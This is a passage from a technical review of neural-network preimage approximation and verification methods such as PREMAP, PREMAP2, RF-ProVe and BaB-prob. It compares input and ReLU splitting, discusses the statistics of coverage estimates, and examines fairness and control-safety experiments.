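Three differences make this comparison rough, the first of which is hardware. PREMAP2 ran on four processor cores without a graphics card, because a graphics card adds overhead on networks this small, while PREMAP presumably used one. Some of PREMAP's time is therefore start-up, since even its runs that needed only one polytope took about two seconds.

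Input splits produce true polytopes, while PREMAP2's pieces can have bent boundaries when it splits deeper neurons. If a user needs linear inequalities, converting these pieces may lower PREMAP2's 0.776 or 0.750.

Some of PREMAP2's improvements don't depend on the kind of split, such as drawing new samples when a subregion has too few and processing several subregions together. An input-splitting version could use these too. Comparing PREMAP2 with input splits and with ReLU splits on the same machine would settle the matter, but nobody has published that comparison.

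### What remains of the rule about dimensions

Zhang and colleagues recommend input splits for low-dimensional problems and ReLU splits for high-dimensional ones. They base this advice on their own experiments, and add that experience with the verifier α,β-CROWN suggests the same.

The advice to split ReLU neurons when the input is high-dimensional is well supported. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also uses ReLU splits, because of their "higher efficacy on high-dimensional input feature spaces". In the traffic-sign experiment, where even the smallest patch has 27 free inputs, ProbSpec's input splits completed at most 5% of the hard cases.

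The rule for low-dimensional inputs no longer holds in general. The lunar lander and Dubinsrejoin both have eight inputs, yet ReLU splits did better on one under-approximation and much worse on the other. Network size is a likely reason, because Dubinsrejoin's controller has 512 hidden neurons to fix one at a time, while the other controllers have 128 each. Its six output inequalities also make under-approximation harder and over-approximation easier, which may be why ten pieces were enough for the over-approximation.

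ReLU splits do well on tiny networks. For the parking task, with 20 hidden neurons, PREMAP2 needed about four pieces and 0.2 seconds to reach a coverage ratio of 1.000. PREMAP's input splits took 1.1 seconds to reach 0.945 with the same number of pieces. On VCAS, with 21 neurons, PREMAP2 reached 0.964 with seven pieces, while input splits reached 0.908 with 15. These averages may not cover exactly the same outputs and networks, but the results are what one would expect when there are few neurons to fix.

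The choice between input and ReLU splits therefore depends on both the number of inputs and the number of unstable neurons. With few inputs and many unstable neurons, splitting an input can improve the approximation more than splitting a neuron.

### The fairness experiment

Björklund and colleagues compared PREMAP2 using ReLU splits with ProbSpec using input splits on an income classifier with very few inputs. The test measures how often the classifier predicts a high income for men and for women. The classifier's training data omitted sex, but the other variables can still be correlated with it.

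People's characteristics are not spread evenly over a box, so both methods use a probability model of the population. PREMAP2 weights each sample by its probability under this model. Both methods also keep each variable close to its range in the data, because very wide ranges would leave most of PREMAP2's samples with almost no weight.

The smaller network has three inputs and two hidden neurons. The larger one has five inputs and two hidden layers of ten and five neurons. The table gives the bounds on the share of each group that receives a high-income prediction.

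| Network | Group | PREMAP2 bounds | PREMAP2 seconds | ProbSpec bounds | ProbSpec seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Women | 0.584–0.584 | Not given | 0.564–0.574 | 1.2 |
| Smaller | Men | 0.695–0.695 | 0.4 | 0.678–0.688 | 1.2 |
| Larger | Women | 0.511–0.532 | 35.5 | 0.464–0.554 | 600 (limit) |
| Larger | Men | 0.669–0.685 | 32.7 | 0.633–0.708 | 600 (limit) |

On the smaller network, PREMAP2 splits both neurons, which gives it an exact linear formula in every piece and closes the gap between its two bounds. ProbSpec's boxes can't match the slanted boundaries and leave a gap of 0.01. On the larger network, PREMAP2 finished in about half a minute with a gap of roughly 0.02, while ProbSpec still had a gap of 0.075 to 0.09 after ten minutes. Having only five inputs strongly favours input splits, but having only 15 neurons favours ReLU splits even more.

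ProbSpec's bounds have the advantage of being the same in every run, while PREMAP2's figures come from weighted samples and vary between runs by up to about 0.03. This variation could explain why both of PREMAP2's estimates for the smaller network lie slightly outside ProbSpec's bounds.

The paper draws a stronger conclusion about the larger network than its figures support. It tests whether the difference between the groups exceeds 0.15 and reports that PREMAP2 proves a violation in every case. A proof requires the smallest possible difference to exceed 0.15, but the lowest share for men minus the highest share for women is only 0.669 − 0.532 = 0.137. The largest possible difference is 0.685 − 0.511 = 0.174, so the result is undecided on the published averages.

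Fairness tests often compare the two shares by their ratio instead, and the usual rule requires a ratio of at least four fifths (0.8). On the published averages, the larger network would narrowly fail, with a ratio of at most 0.532/0.669 = 0.795, though variation between runs could reverse this. The smaller network would pass, with a ratio of 0.584/0.695 = 0.84.

### How a ReLU split can shrink the input box

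PREMAP allows input splits or ReLU splits, "but not both simultaneously". PREMAP2 comes closest to combining them. After splitting on a neuron, it computes what the split implies for earlier neurons and for the inputs, so a ReLU split can also narrow the input box.

Suppose we cut at a neuron with pre-activation h and look at an earlier layer, or at the inputs themselves. Call its values v₁, v₂, …, with each vₖ between lₖ and uₖ. Linear relaxation gives a lower bound

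a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b ≤ h.

In the branch where h < 0, the left-hand side must also be negative. To find the limit on one value vⱼ, let every other term take its smallest possible value and call the sum of these

cⱼ = the sum over k ≠ j of min(aₖlₖ, aₖuₖ).

Then aⱼvⱼ < −(b + cⱼ), and dividing by aⱼ gives a new limit:

- if aⱼ > 0, then vⱼ < −(b + cⱼ)/aⱼ, which may lower uⱼ;
- if aⱼ < 0, then vⱼ > −(b + cⱼ)/aⱼ, which may raise lⱼ.

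For the branch h ≥ 0, PREMAP2 uses the upper bound on h, replaces each minimum with a maximum, and reverses the two inequalities. It then runs ordinary linear relaxation forwards from the narrower ranges to update the bounds on later neurons.

In the k-neuron example, suppose we split on ReLU(3x). In the negative branch, a = 3 and b and c are zero, so the new constraint is x < 0 and the box shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0]. In the other branch, it shrinks to [0, 1]. Every other neuron then has a fixed sign in the forward pass. One ReLU split now achieves as much as the input split, and we no longer risk needing 2ᵏ branches.

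In the max network, by contrast, splitting on the ReLU doesn't tighten the input bounds. In the branch y − x < 0, the largest possible x is 1, so the formula gives only y < 1. For the other input, it gives x > 0. The input square already sets both limits. The branch is a triangle that touches all four sides of the square, so no smaller box contains it.

A short calculation shows when the box can shrink. Let L be the minimum of the linear lower bound, and let wⱼ be the amount by which input j alone can change that bound. In the negative branch, input j keeps the fraction −L/wⱼ of its range, or all of it if this fraction is 1 or more. In the k-neuron example the fraction is one half. But if 784 inputs contribute equally and the neuron's range is centred on zero, −L is 392 times as large as wⱼ, and nothing shrinks. With many inputs, the box narrows only if the neuron was nearly always active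 to begin with, or if a few inputs dominate it. (The positive branch mirrors this.)

That fits the small gain from this tightening in the image tests. Björklund and colleagues attribute the small gain to the extra computation and suggest switching the tightening off for larger networks. Based on the calculation above, though, there may also be little to tighten on images, at least at the input.

PREMAP2's shortcut for neurons whose samples all have the same sign can have a similar effect without shrinking the box. In the k-neuron example, every sample in the negative branch has x < 0, so the shortcut would fix all the remaining neurons at once. It would also work when the neurons all change sign along the same slanted plane, in which case the box does not shrink.

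### Verifiers that use both kinds of information

Yes-or-no verifiers take this idea further. Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, turns the sign of each split neuron into a linear constraint on the inputs. Its "relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box using essentially the same formula as PREMAP2. Its "complete clipping" computes the range of another neuron under the constraint, without changing the box.

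Adding a second neuron with pre-activation 2(y − x) to the max network shows the difference. In the branch y − x ≤ 0, relaxed clipping can't shrink the square, so this neuron's range remains [−2, 2]. Complete clipping maximises 2(y − x) over only the part of the square where y − x ≤ 0. The maximum is 0, so the neuron is inactive.

With one constraint, this maximisation reduces to a search over a single multiplier, which the method solves exactly by sorting. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues timed this at 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, while a standard linear-programming solver took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten iterations.

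On four image benchmarks with ReLU splits, clipping raised the number of properties that β-CROWN verified from 334 to 351. Gains were larger on low-dimensional benchmarks with input splits, where the constraints come from the output bound instead of from split neurons. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 79%, from 7.2 million to 1.5 million. Relaxed clipping needed 2.6 million but finished sooner, in 150 seconds instead of 169. On another benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer than no clipping.

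Clip-and-Verify still uses one kind of split per problem, whereas CLIPPER, a verifier from Akinwande and colleagues, chooses the kind for each split. CLIPPER checks whether a neural controller keeps a system away from unsafe states over a series of time steps. It can split on one coordinate of the system's state at any time step, which at step 0 is an ordinary input split, or on a neuron in the controller.

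CLIPPER compares ReLU and input splits by computing the gradient of the final bound with respect to each neuron and each state coordinate. It uses the size of the gradient to estimate each split's benefit and picks the split with the largest estimate. This needs only a backward pass, so CLIPPER doesn't have to bound both halves of every candidate split.

Gradients can be too crude a guide, though. If we take them to be the coefficients in the linear bound, then in the max network the bound (x + y + 1)/2 has a coefficient of ½ for each of x, y and the neuron's pre-activation. The three splits therefore get the same score, although one gives 100% coverage and the other two give 47.2%. Akinwande and colleagues leave better scoring rules to future work.

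CLIPPER's experiments don't show how much it gains from splitting both inputs and neurons, because none of them removed the neuron splits. They compared splitting states at every time step with splitting them only at the start, and stopped both after 96 pieces. Splitting at every step gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller on two benchmarks and took 25% and 15% longer.

None of these programs returns a preimage. CLIPPER outputs boxes that contain the states a system can reach, which is the opposite direction from a preimage. Clip-and-Verify and DCut both decide whether a property holds, and DCut cuts the input box along planes taken from neurons. BaB-prob splits only on neurons and bounds a probability. No preimage method appears to alternate between input and ReLU splits.

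### How a preimage method could mix them

Input and ReLU splits can be combined, because a subregion can carry both a box and a list of neuron signs. An input split halves the box, a ReLU split adds a sign, and the bounds remain valid after either. The difficulty is choosing which to use at each step. Given the tie in the max network, a cautious rule would be to compute polytopes for both the best-scoring neuron split and the best-scoring input split, then keep the split that adds more volume. This means bounding four regions per split instead of two, still far fewer than the 16 that PREMAP's greedy rule bounds for eight inputs.

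A simpler combination, which needs no new algorithm, is to run input splits first and then start a ReLU-splitting run in each of the boxes with the largest remaining gaps. This works because every subregion of an input-splitting run is a box, and PREMAP and PREMAP2 both accept a box as their starting region. The results stay disjoint because the boxes don't overlap. The reverse order is harder because the branches of a ReLU split are generally not boxes.

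For example, suppose a network has the neurons ReLU(x₁), ReLU(2x₁), ReLU(3x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. One input cut at x₁ = 0 fixes the first three neurons. One ReLU cut in each half then fixes the fourth, so after three cuts the network is linear in every piece. Input cuts alone cannot make every piece linear, because the fourth neuron's boundary is slanted. No published experiment has tested the two-stage approach on a real network, so its benefit there is unknown.

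### An order for deciding

1. Bound the whole box once. If the polytope already meets the target, no split is needed. Otherwise, count the inputs that vary and the neurons that are unstable.
2. If 27 or more inputs vary, use ReLU splits. The comparisons above include no problems with between 9 and 26 inputs, so test both kinds in that range.
3. With eight inputs or fewer, check what the result is for. If another program needs exact volumes or plain linear inequalities, start with input splits, which give true polytopes without any conversion.
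4. If at most a few dozen neurons are unstable, use ReLU splits. They have a realistic chance of fixing every neuron that matters.
5. For an over-approximation with more unstable neurons than that, try PREMAP2's ReLU splits first, since they were faster on all three controllers. Keep any parts that its shortcuts remove, so that the result still contains the whole preimage.
6. For an under-approximation with hundreds of unstable neurons, run both kinds for half a minute and continue with the one whose coverage is rising faster. In the published runs, this time was enough for PREMAP2 to finish the cart-pole and the lunar lander.
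7. If an input-splitting run slows down before it reaches the target, pass the boxes with the largest gaps to a ReLU-splitting run. If a ReLU-splitting run covers almost nothing, as PREMAP's did on Dubinsrejoin, halve the original box along a few inputs and start again in each part.

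## Measuring coverage and deciding what is guaranteed

Linear bounds prove that every input in an under-approximation's polytopes meets the output condition, provided the method describes its ReLU splits soundly. The polytopes also cover a stated share of the preimage, such as 90%. PREMAP and PREMAP2 estimate that share from random samples, so it has a margin of error.

### Showing that at least 90% of inputs are safe

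Zhang and colleagues define a quantitative property as the claim that at least a fraction p of the volume of an input set I maps to outputs that satisfy a condition O. Even with p = 1, this is slightly weaker than ordinary verification, because some inputs can still violate O if together they have zero volume.

PREMAP's procedure returns "true" once its under-approximation T satisfies vol(T) ≥ p × vol(I). The proof that this answer is correct uses the exact volume of T, but the published algorithm estimates that volume from samples. If the estimate is slightly too high, the procedure can return "true" for a false property.

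The paper applies the procedure to three tasks with p = 0.9:

| Task | Situation | Correct action | Polytopes | Seconds | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Own aircraft climbing, intruder descending | Clear of conflict | 6 | 5.6 | 90.8% |
| Cart-pole | Cart right of centre and moving right | Push left | 11 | 12.1 | 90.0% |
| Lunar lander | Descending fast towards the pad | Fire main engine | 120 | 429.5 | 90.0% |

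Hoeffding's inequality shows how much the cart-pole result can support. For N independent samples, the estimated share differs from the true share by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this probability to 5% gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2N).

The team's 2023 experiments used 10,000 samples, which makes ε 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. An estimate of 90.0% therefore supports a claim of at least 88.6%. A claim of at least 90% would require an estimate of about 91.4%.

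Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it must hold for every possible share. For shares near 90%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.6 percentage points. With this margin, the VCAS result meets the target, but the other two still don't.

Both margins are valid only if the polytopes are fixed before the samples are drawn. PREMAP checks its estimate after each split and stops the first time it reaches the target, which favours estimates that happen to be too high. Reusing the samples that guided the slope tuning would add to this bias. A simple remedy is to set a slightly higher target, say 92%, then freeze the polytopes and test them on new samples. For input splits, testing a sample means evaluating a few linear inequalities, so very large sample sizes are practical. About 1.8 million samples reduce the Hoeffding margin to 0.1 percentage points.

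For the cart-pole, we could even avoid sampling. Its output condition is a single inequality, so with input splits each polytope is a four-dimensional box cut by one half-space. Rescale the box to the unit cube and flip coordinates where necessary, so that the half-space becomes a·u ≤ b with all coefficients positive. In d dimensions, its volume is exactly

1/(d!·a₁⋯a_d) × Σᵥ (−1)^|v| · max(b − a·v, 0)ᵈ,

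where v runs over the corners of the cube and |v| is the number of ones in v. In the toy network, the first triangle, x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, becomes u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.5. Only the corner (0, 0) contributes, which gives 0.5²/2 = 0.125 of the square, or an area of 0.5. A cart-pole polytope needs 16 terms, so all eleven need 176. Conditions with several inequalities have no such short formula, and exact volumes quickly become expensive as the number of inputs grows.

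An over-approximation can disprove a quantitative property but can't prove one. If its volume is below p × vol(I), the preimage's volume is too, so the property is false. This check would be useful with input splits, where the published procedure may otherwise never reach a justified "false".

### Small preimages need more samples

The coverage ratio is harder to estimate than the share of the box, because its denominator is the unknown volume of the preimage. Only samples that land in the preimage are useful for estimating how much of it the polytopes cover.

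If the preimage fills 90% of the box, about 9,000 of 10,000 samples are useful, and the margin of error is about 1.4 points. If it fills 1%, only about 100 are useful, and the margin grows to 13.6 points. If the reported coverage is then 75%, the true coverage could be anywhere from 61% to 89%. Anyone who uses preimages to map rare failures therefore needs far more samples, or a smaller box around the failures.

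### How PREMAP2 keeps its samples useful

Splitting worsens the shortage of samples, so PREMAP2 draws new ones when a subregion has too few. It starts with 10,000 points and by default tops up each subregion to 2,000. At first it samples the input box and keeps the points that fall in the subregion. After ten splits that each halve the region, about one point in 1,024 falls in the subregion, so collecting 2,000 would take about two million draws.

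Björklund and colleagues therefore switch to hit-and-run sampling, which moves around inside a polytope:

1. Start from a point inside the polytope.
2. Pick a random direction and find where the line through the point leaves the polytope on each side.
3. Move to a random point on that segment, with every position equally likely.
4. Repeat, recording a point only after several moves, because consecutive points are correlated.

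Over many moves, the points spread evenly through the polytope, and PREMAP2 then discards any on the wrong side of a split.

To find the volume of a subregion, PREMAP2 multiplies the volume of the input box by the fraction of samples that fell on the subregion's side of each split. Each fraction has sampling error, and PREMAP2 estimates the combined error by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of the same size from the existing samples, with replacement, and recalculates the volumes. After, say, 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results gives a confidence interval.

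The two sides of a split need the same bootstrap samples. Suppose a split divides 2,000 points evenly, and the polytopes cover both sides completely. A bootstrap sample that puts 1,040 points on one side puts 960 on the other, so the total coverage is always 100%. Bootstrapping the sides separately would give the total a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, when it should be zero. PREMAP2 avoids this error at every level by adding up the subregions within each bootstrap repetition before it calculates the interval.

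With 2,000 samples, most of the 90% intervals for random image patches were less than one percentage point wide. They were this narrow partly because the preimage nearly fills the box for most patches. For a simple random sample of 2,000 points, a 90% interval is about 0.7 points wide if the true share is 99%, but 3.7 points wide if it is 50%.

Björklund and colleagues also checked the intervals against the ordinary estimates, which fell inside them at least 90% of the time. This is a weak test because both presumably come from the same samples. Comparing the intervals with exact volumes, or with estimates from a much larger independent sample, would be stricter.

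Bootstrapping also fails when every sample lies inside the polytopes, because every resample then gives 100% coverage and the interval has zero width. A small part could still be uncovered. If a fraction q is uncovered, 2,000 independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)²⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% for q = 0.15%.

### When some inputs matter more than others

Measuring coverage by volume treats every input in the box as equally likely. PREMAP2 can instead give each sample x a weight w(x) and use weighted averages. The weights affect the size estimates and the tuning of the bounds, but every point in the polytopes still meets the condition.

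In one example, Björklund and colleagues placed patches on a dark photograph of a traffic sign. A real sticker would probably be dark too, but it could contain a reflector, so they allowed every colour and gave bright pixels less weight. A patch pixel keeps its full weight if it is no brighter than the brightest pixel in the photograph. Above that brightness, the weight falls, reaching zero for pure white. The weight of a patch is the product of its pixel weights. This weighting placed even less importance on patches away from the sign than equal weights did.

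If a few samples have most of the weight, the estimate depends mainly on those few. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all weights are equal, and it is 1 when one sample has all the weight. Björklund and colleagues suggest treating anything below 1% of the actual sample size as a warning. With the brightness weights, the effective sample size was at least 30% of the actual size. In the fairness experiment, where the weights came from a model of the population, it was only 3.8% for women and 6.9% for men with the larger network.

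Of 10,000 initial samples, 3.8% is 380. For a share near one half, 380 samples give a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is similar to the variation of up to 2.9 points between runs. The fairness estimates are therefore much less precise than estimates from 10,000 samples would be, even though they pass the 1% test.

### What volume means for images

With hundreds of inputs, a small increase in each input's range greatly increases the volume of the box. In the digit experiment, raising the allowed change per pixel from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume by 10⁵², ignoring clipping to the valid range from black to white. Clipping makes little difference for pure black background pixels, because their range still grows from 0.06 to 0.07. Almost all of the larger box therefore lies outside the smaller one, and uniform samples from it practically never land in the smaller box.

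High coverage therefore guarantees little about the worst case. Suppose each of 784 pixels can change by any amount from −1 to 1, in units of the largest allowed change, and the classifier fails when the changes add up to more than 78.4. Uniformly random changes mostly cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 16. Fewer than one image in a million fails, so the safe set covers over 99.9999% of the box. But an attacker can cause a failure very close to the original image by raising every pixel by slightly more than a tenth of the allowed amount.

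The same caution applies when Björklund and colleagues use their moving 4 × 4 patch to explain predictions. At each position, they estimate what share of all possible patches leaves the prediction unchanged. A low share marks an important part of the image. They tested this on pictures that combine one traffic sign with three unrelated images, and all the highlighted patches were in the quadrant with the sign.

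But in about a fifth of the explanations, they found no patch that changed the prediction. Each patch has 48 free colour values, so random sampling could easily miss a carefully designed one. For these cases, they also used the time PREMAP2 needed at each position as a sign of importance. With this addition, the ranking came close to that of SHAP, the best of three established explanation methods in their test.

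### What "100% coverage" establishes

Random noise and a deliberate attack therefore call for different evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with the verifier α,β-CROWN on four tasks:

| Task | Input range | α,β-CROWN | Seconds | PREMAP coverage | Polytopes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole speed −1.642 to −1.546 | Yes | 3.3 | 100.0% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Cart-pole | Pole speed −1.642 to 0 | No | 6.9 | 94.9% | 2 | 3.6 |
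| Digits | Change per pixel up to 0.026 | Yes | 3.4 | 100.0% | 1 | 2.6 |
| Digits | Change per pixel up to 0.04 | Unknown | 267.1 | 100.0% | 2 | 3.0 |

The paper gives the 100% coverage in the last row only "up to sampling error". PREMAP proved that the network classifies every image in its two polytopes correctly, and every sampled image lay in one of them. With 10,000 independent samples, this supports a coverage of at least 99.97%, at 95% confidence. There could still be a misclassified image outside the polytopes, so PREMAP did not solve in three seconds the problem that the verifier couldn't solve in over four minutes.

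The rest can be small in volume and still extend a long way. In 784 dimensions, a box that spans 99% of every pixel's range has only 0.04% of the original box's volume.

A short calculation could turn "100%" into a proof. For each subregion and each output inequality, it finds the smallest value of the linear lower bound over the surrounding box, using the low end of the range for each input variable with a positive coefficient and the high end for each with a negative one. If none of these values is below zero, the polytopes leave nothing out and the answer is "yes" for every input. PREMAP may fail this test even where a verifier would succeed, because it tunes its bounds for volume and may exclude a corner of the box to cover more volume elsewhere.

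If the test fails, a verifier can still use the polytopes to narrow its search, because any violating input must lie in the part of the box outside them.

### Accepting a small share of wrong inputs

PREMAP guarantees its regions but estimates their coverage. In their 2025 paper on learnability, Marzari and colleagues also relax the guarantee on the regions. They ask for polytopes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, cover a fraction c of the preimage and have at most a fraction ε of their inputs outside it.

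RF-ProVe treats the network as a black box and computes no linear bounds. It labels 20,000 random inputs according to whether they meet the condition and trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each leaf of a tree is a box in the input space. RF-ProVe keeps the leaves in which every labeled input meets the condition, then tests each one with further samples.

The number of test samples follows from a short argument. If less than a fraction R of a box is good, the chance that n independent samples are all good is below Rⁿ. Requiring Rⁿ ≤ δ gives

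n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this is 1,379 samples, regardless of the number of inputs or the size of the network. RF-ProVe rejects a box if any of the new samples is bad.

The guarantee is weaker for the whole collection than for a single box. Testing more boxes makes it more likely that a bad one passes. For 1,024 candidates, dividing δ by 1,024 corrects this and only doubles the number of samples per box, to 2,761. The boxes may also overlap, so bad inputs can make up a larger share of their union than of any single box. RF-ProVe also skips drawing new samples if a leaf already contains enough good training points, even though it picked the leaf because those points were good. Always drawing new samples would avoid this problem.

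The paper also proves a lower limit on coverage, but it doesn't apply to the experiments. The theorem assumes that the preimage consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the smallest cell the trees can resolve, and guarantees coverage of at least ((k − 2)/k)ᴺ for N inputs. With k = 10, this is 41% for four inputs and 17% for eight. The theorem also requires enough training samples to fill every cell. For four inputs and the trees' depth of five, that is more than a billion samples by the paper's formula, but the experiments used 20,000. RF-ProVe instead estimates its coverage from samples, as PREMAP does.

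Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with PREMAP and with ε-ProVe, a 2024 method from the same group. ε-ProVe repeatedly splits the input box and uses samples to estimate the network's output range on each piece. Because it uses a single tree, it often breaks the preimage into many small boxes. The coverage target was 90% for VCAS and Dubinsrejoin, and 75% for the others.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Wrong inputs | Seconds |
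|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0 | 32.4 |
| Cart-pole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2.0 |
| Cart-pole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85.4 |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
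| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59.0 |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656.5 |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260.2 |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66.0 |

On Dubinsrejoin, RF-ProVe covered more of the preimage than PREMAP in a tenth of the time, with about a seventh as many regions. Its advantage over ε-ProVe is mainly compactness, since ε-ProVe was faster on the cart-pole and the lunar lander. The comparison did not include PREMAP2.

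The extra sampling matters most on the harder tasks. Without it, the share of wrong inputs was about 3.5% on both the lunar lander and Dubinsrejoin, and RF-ProVe returned more boxes. On the cart-pole, the share of wrong inputs rose only from 0.3% to 0.39%.

Whether having 0.3% wrong inputs is acceptable depends on how the regions are used. Including a few harmless states matters little when the regions describe dangerous states to avoid. But if a controller may act freely anywhere inside regions labelled safe, the wrong inputs could cause an accident, and PREMAP's guarantee is worth the extra time.

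### Bounding a probability directly

Some users need only the probability that a condition holds, not a list of regions. For them, *BaB-prob* splits on neurons and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability in each branch.

The lower bound for a branch counts only inputs that the linear bounds on the split neurons and the output guarantee are in the branch and meet the condition. The upper bound counts every input that these linear bounds don't rule out. Adding up the bounds for all branches gives bounds on the whole probability. The method returns "true" if the total lower bound reaches the required probability and "false" if the total upper bound is below it. Otherwise, it splits the branch with the largest gap between its bounds.

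For the toy network with all inputs equally likely, the true probability that y ≥ 0.5 is 53%. Splitting on the first neuron gives bounds of 31% and 62.5%, if the upper bound uses slopes of 1. The bounds meet at 53% once both neurons are fixed in every branch.

The paper proves that BaB-prob is sound and complete if the probabilities are calculated exactly. For normally distributed inputs, each branch requires the probability that several normal variables are all below given limits, which can be slow to calculate in high dimensions. The experiments therefore estimate the probabilities by sampling, much as PREMAP estimates volumes. BaB-prob also calculates the confidence of its final answer, which exceeded 99.99% on nearly all problems.

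The tests add random noise to an input and check whether the network keeps its prediction with at least 95% probability. The table shows the share of problems that each method decided within two minutes. PROVEN uses linear bounds without splitting. The input-splitting method comes from Boetius and colleagues. One version of BaB-prob splits neurons layer by layer, starting with the first layer. The other combines the verifiers' BaBSR score with a limit on each neuron's uncertainty level.

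| Problem | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splits | Neurons by layer | Neurons by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, six layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| Digits, convolutional, 32 channels | 784 | 23% | 0% | 53% | 83% |
| safenlp benchmark | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Control tasks (cersyve) | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| linearizenn benchmark | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |

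Neuron splits were clearly better with 30 or more inputs. With five or fewer, the better choice depended on the network. Input splits decided almost twice as many ACAS Xu problems, where each network has 300 hidden neurons to split, but neuron splits did better on the control tasks. This supports choosing a split by the number of neurons as well as the number of inputs.

Splitting layer by layer worked best on the fully connected digit networks. In this order, every split neuron has an uncertainty level of zero. On convolutional networks, the early layers have so many neurons that working through them in order wastes time, and the score helps find the important ones.

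### Using estimated regions to train a safer certificate

An approximation without a guarantee can also be useful if a later step supplies one. Clement and colleagues use such approximations to train a safety certificate, a network V that marks a state x of a control system as safe when V(x) ≤ 0. Every marked state must satisfy the safety limits and lead to a next state that is also marked safe, so a system that starts in a marked state stays within its limits indefinitely.

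The usual training method searches for individual states that break a condition, corrects the network on them, and then runs an exact verifier. If the search misses a cluster of failures, the verifier finds one of them and training must resume. Clement and colleagues instead approximate the whole set of failures with boxes, using decision trees as in RF-ProVe, and draw training examples from the boxes. They check each example before using it, so a box containing some correct states only makes sampling less efficient. The verifier still provides the final guarantee.

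The table compares the two ways of finding failures. The certified share is the percentage of truly safe states that the certificate marks as safe. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Certified share, individual search | Certified share, regions | Seconds, individual search | Seconds, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
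| Cart-pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |
| Small racing car | None within 150 minutes | 61.6% | Over 9,000 | 1,729 |

Training was faster on every task. The certified share rose substantially only on the robot arm, and only the new method produced a certificate for the racing car. The share didn't grow on the cart-pole, although the abstract reports larger certified regions on all benchmarks. Clement and colleagues attribute the lack of growth to curved failure boundaries, which axis-aligned boxes describe poorly. They suggest trying polyhedra in future work, and slanted polytopes like PREMAP's might fit better.

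Each certified share comes from 100,000 sampled states, so its sampling margin is below half a percentage point. Results vary more between training runs. On the robot arm, the standard deviation across runs was 8.3 points for the individual search and 2.2 for the region-based method, so the 21-point gain is probably real even with only three runs.

A separate test replaced the boxes with uniform random sampling and left the rest of the training unchanged. On the robot arm, random sampling produced no verified certificate in 5,000 training steps, while the region-based method produced one in about 2,130. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from locating the failures rather than from adding training examples.

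The verifier proves the two conditions for a neural model of the system's motion, so the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate. Clement and colleagues also used the racing-car certificate to override unsafe steering commands. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the car had no collisions, compared with five under the original controller and four under the backup controller alone.
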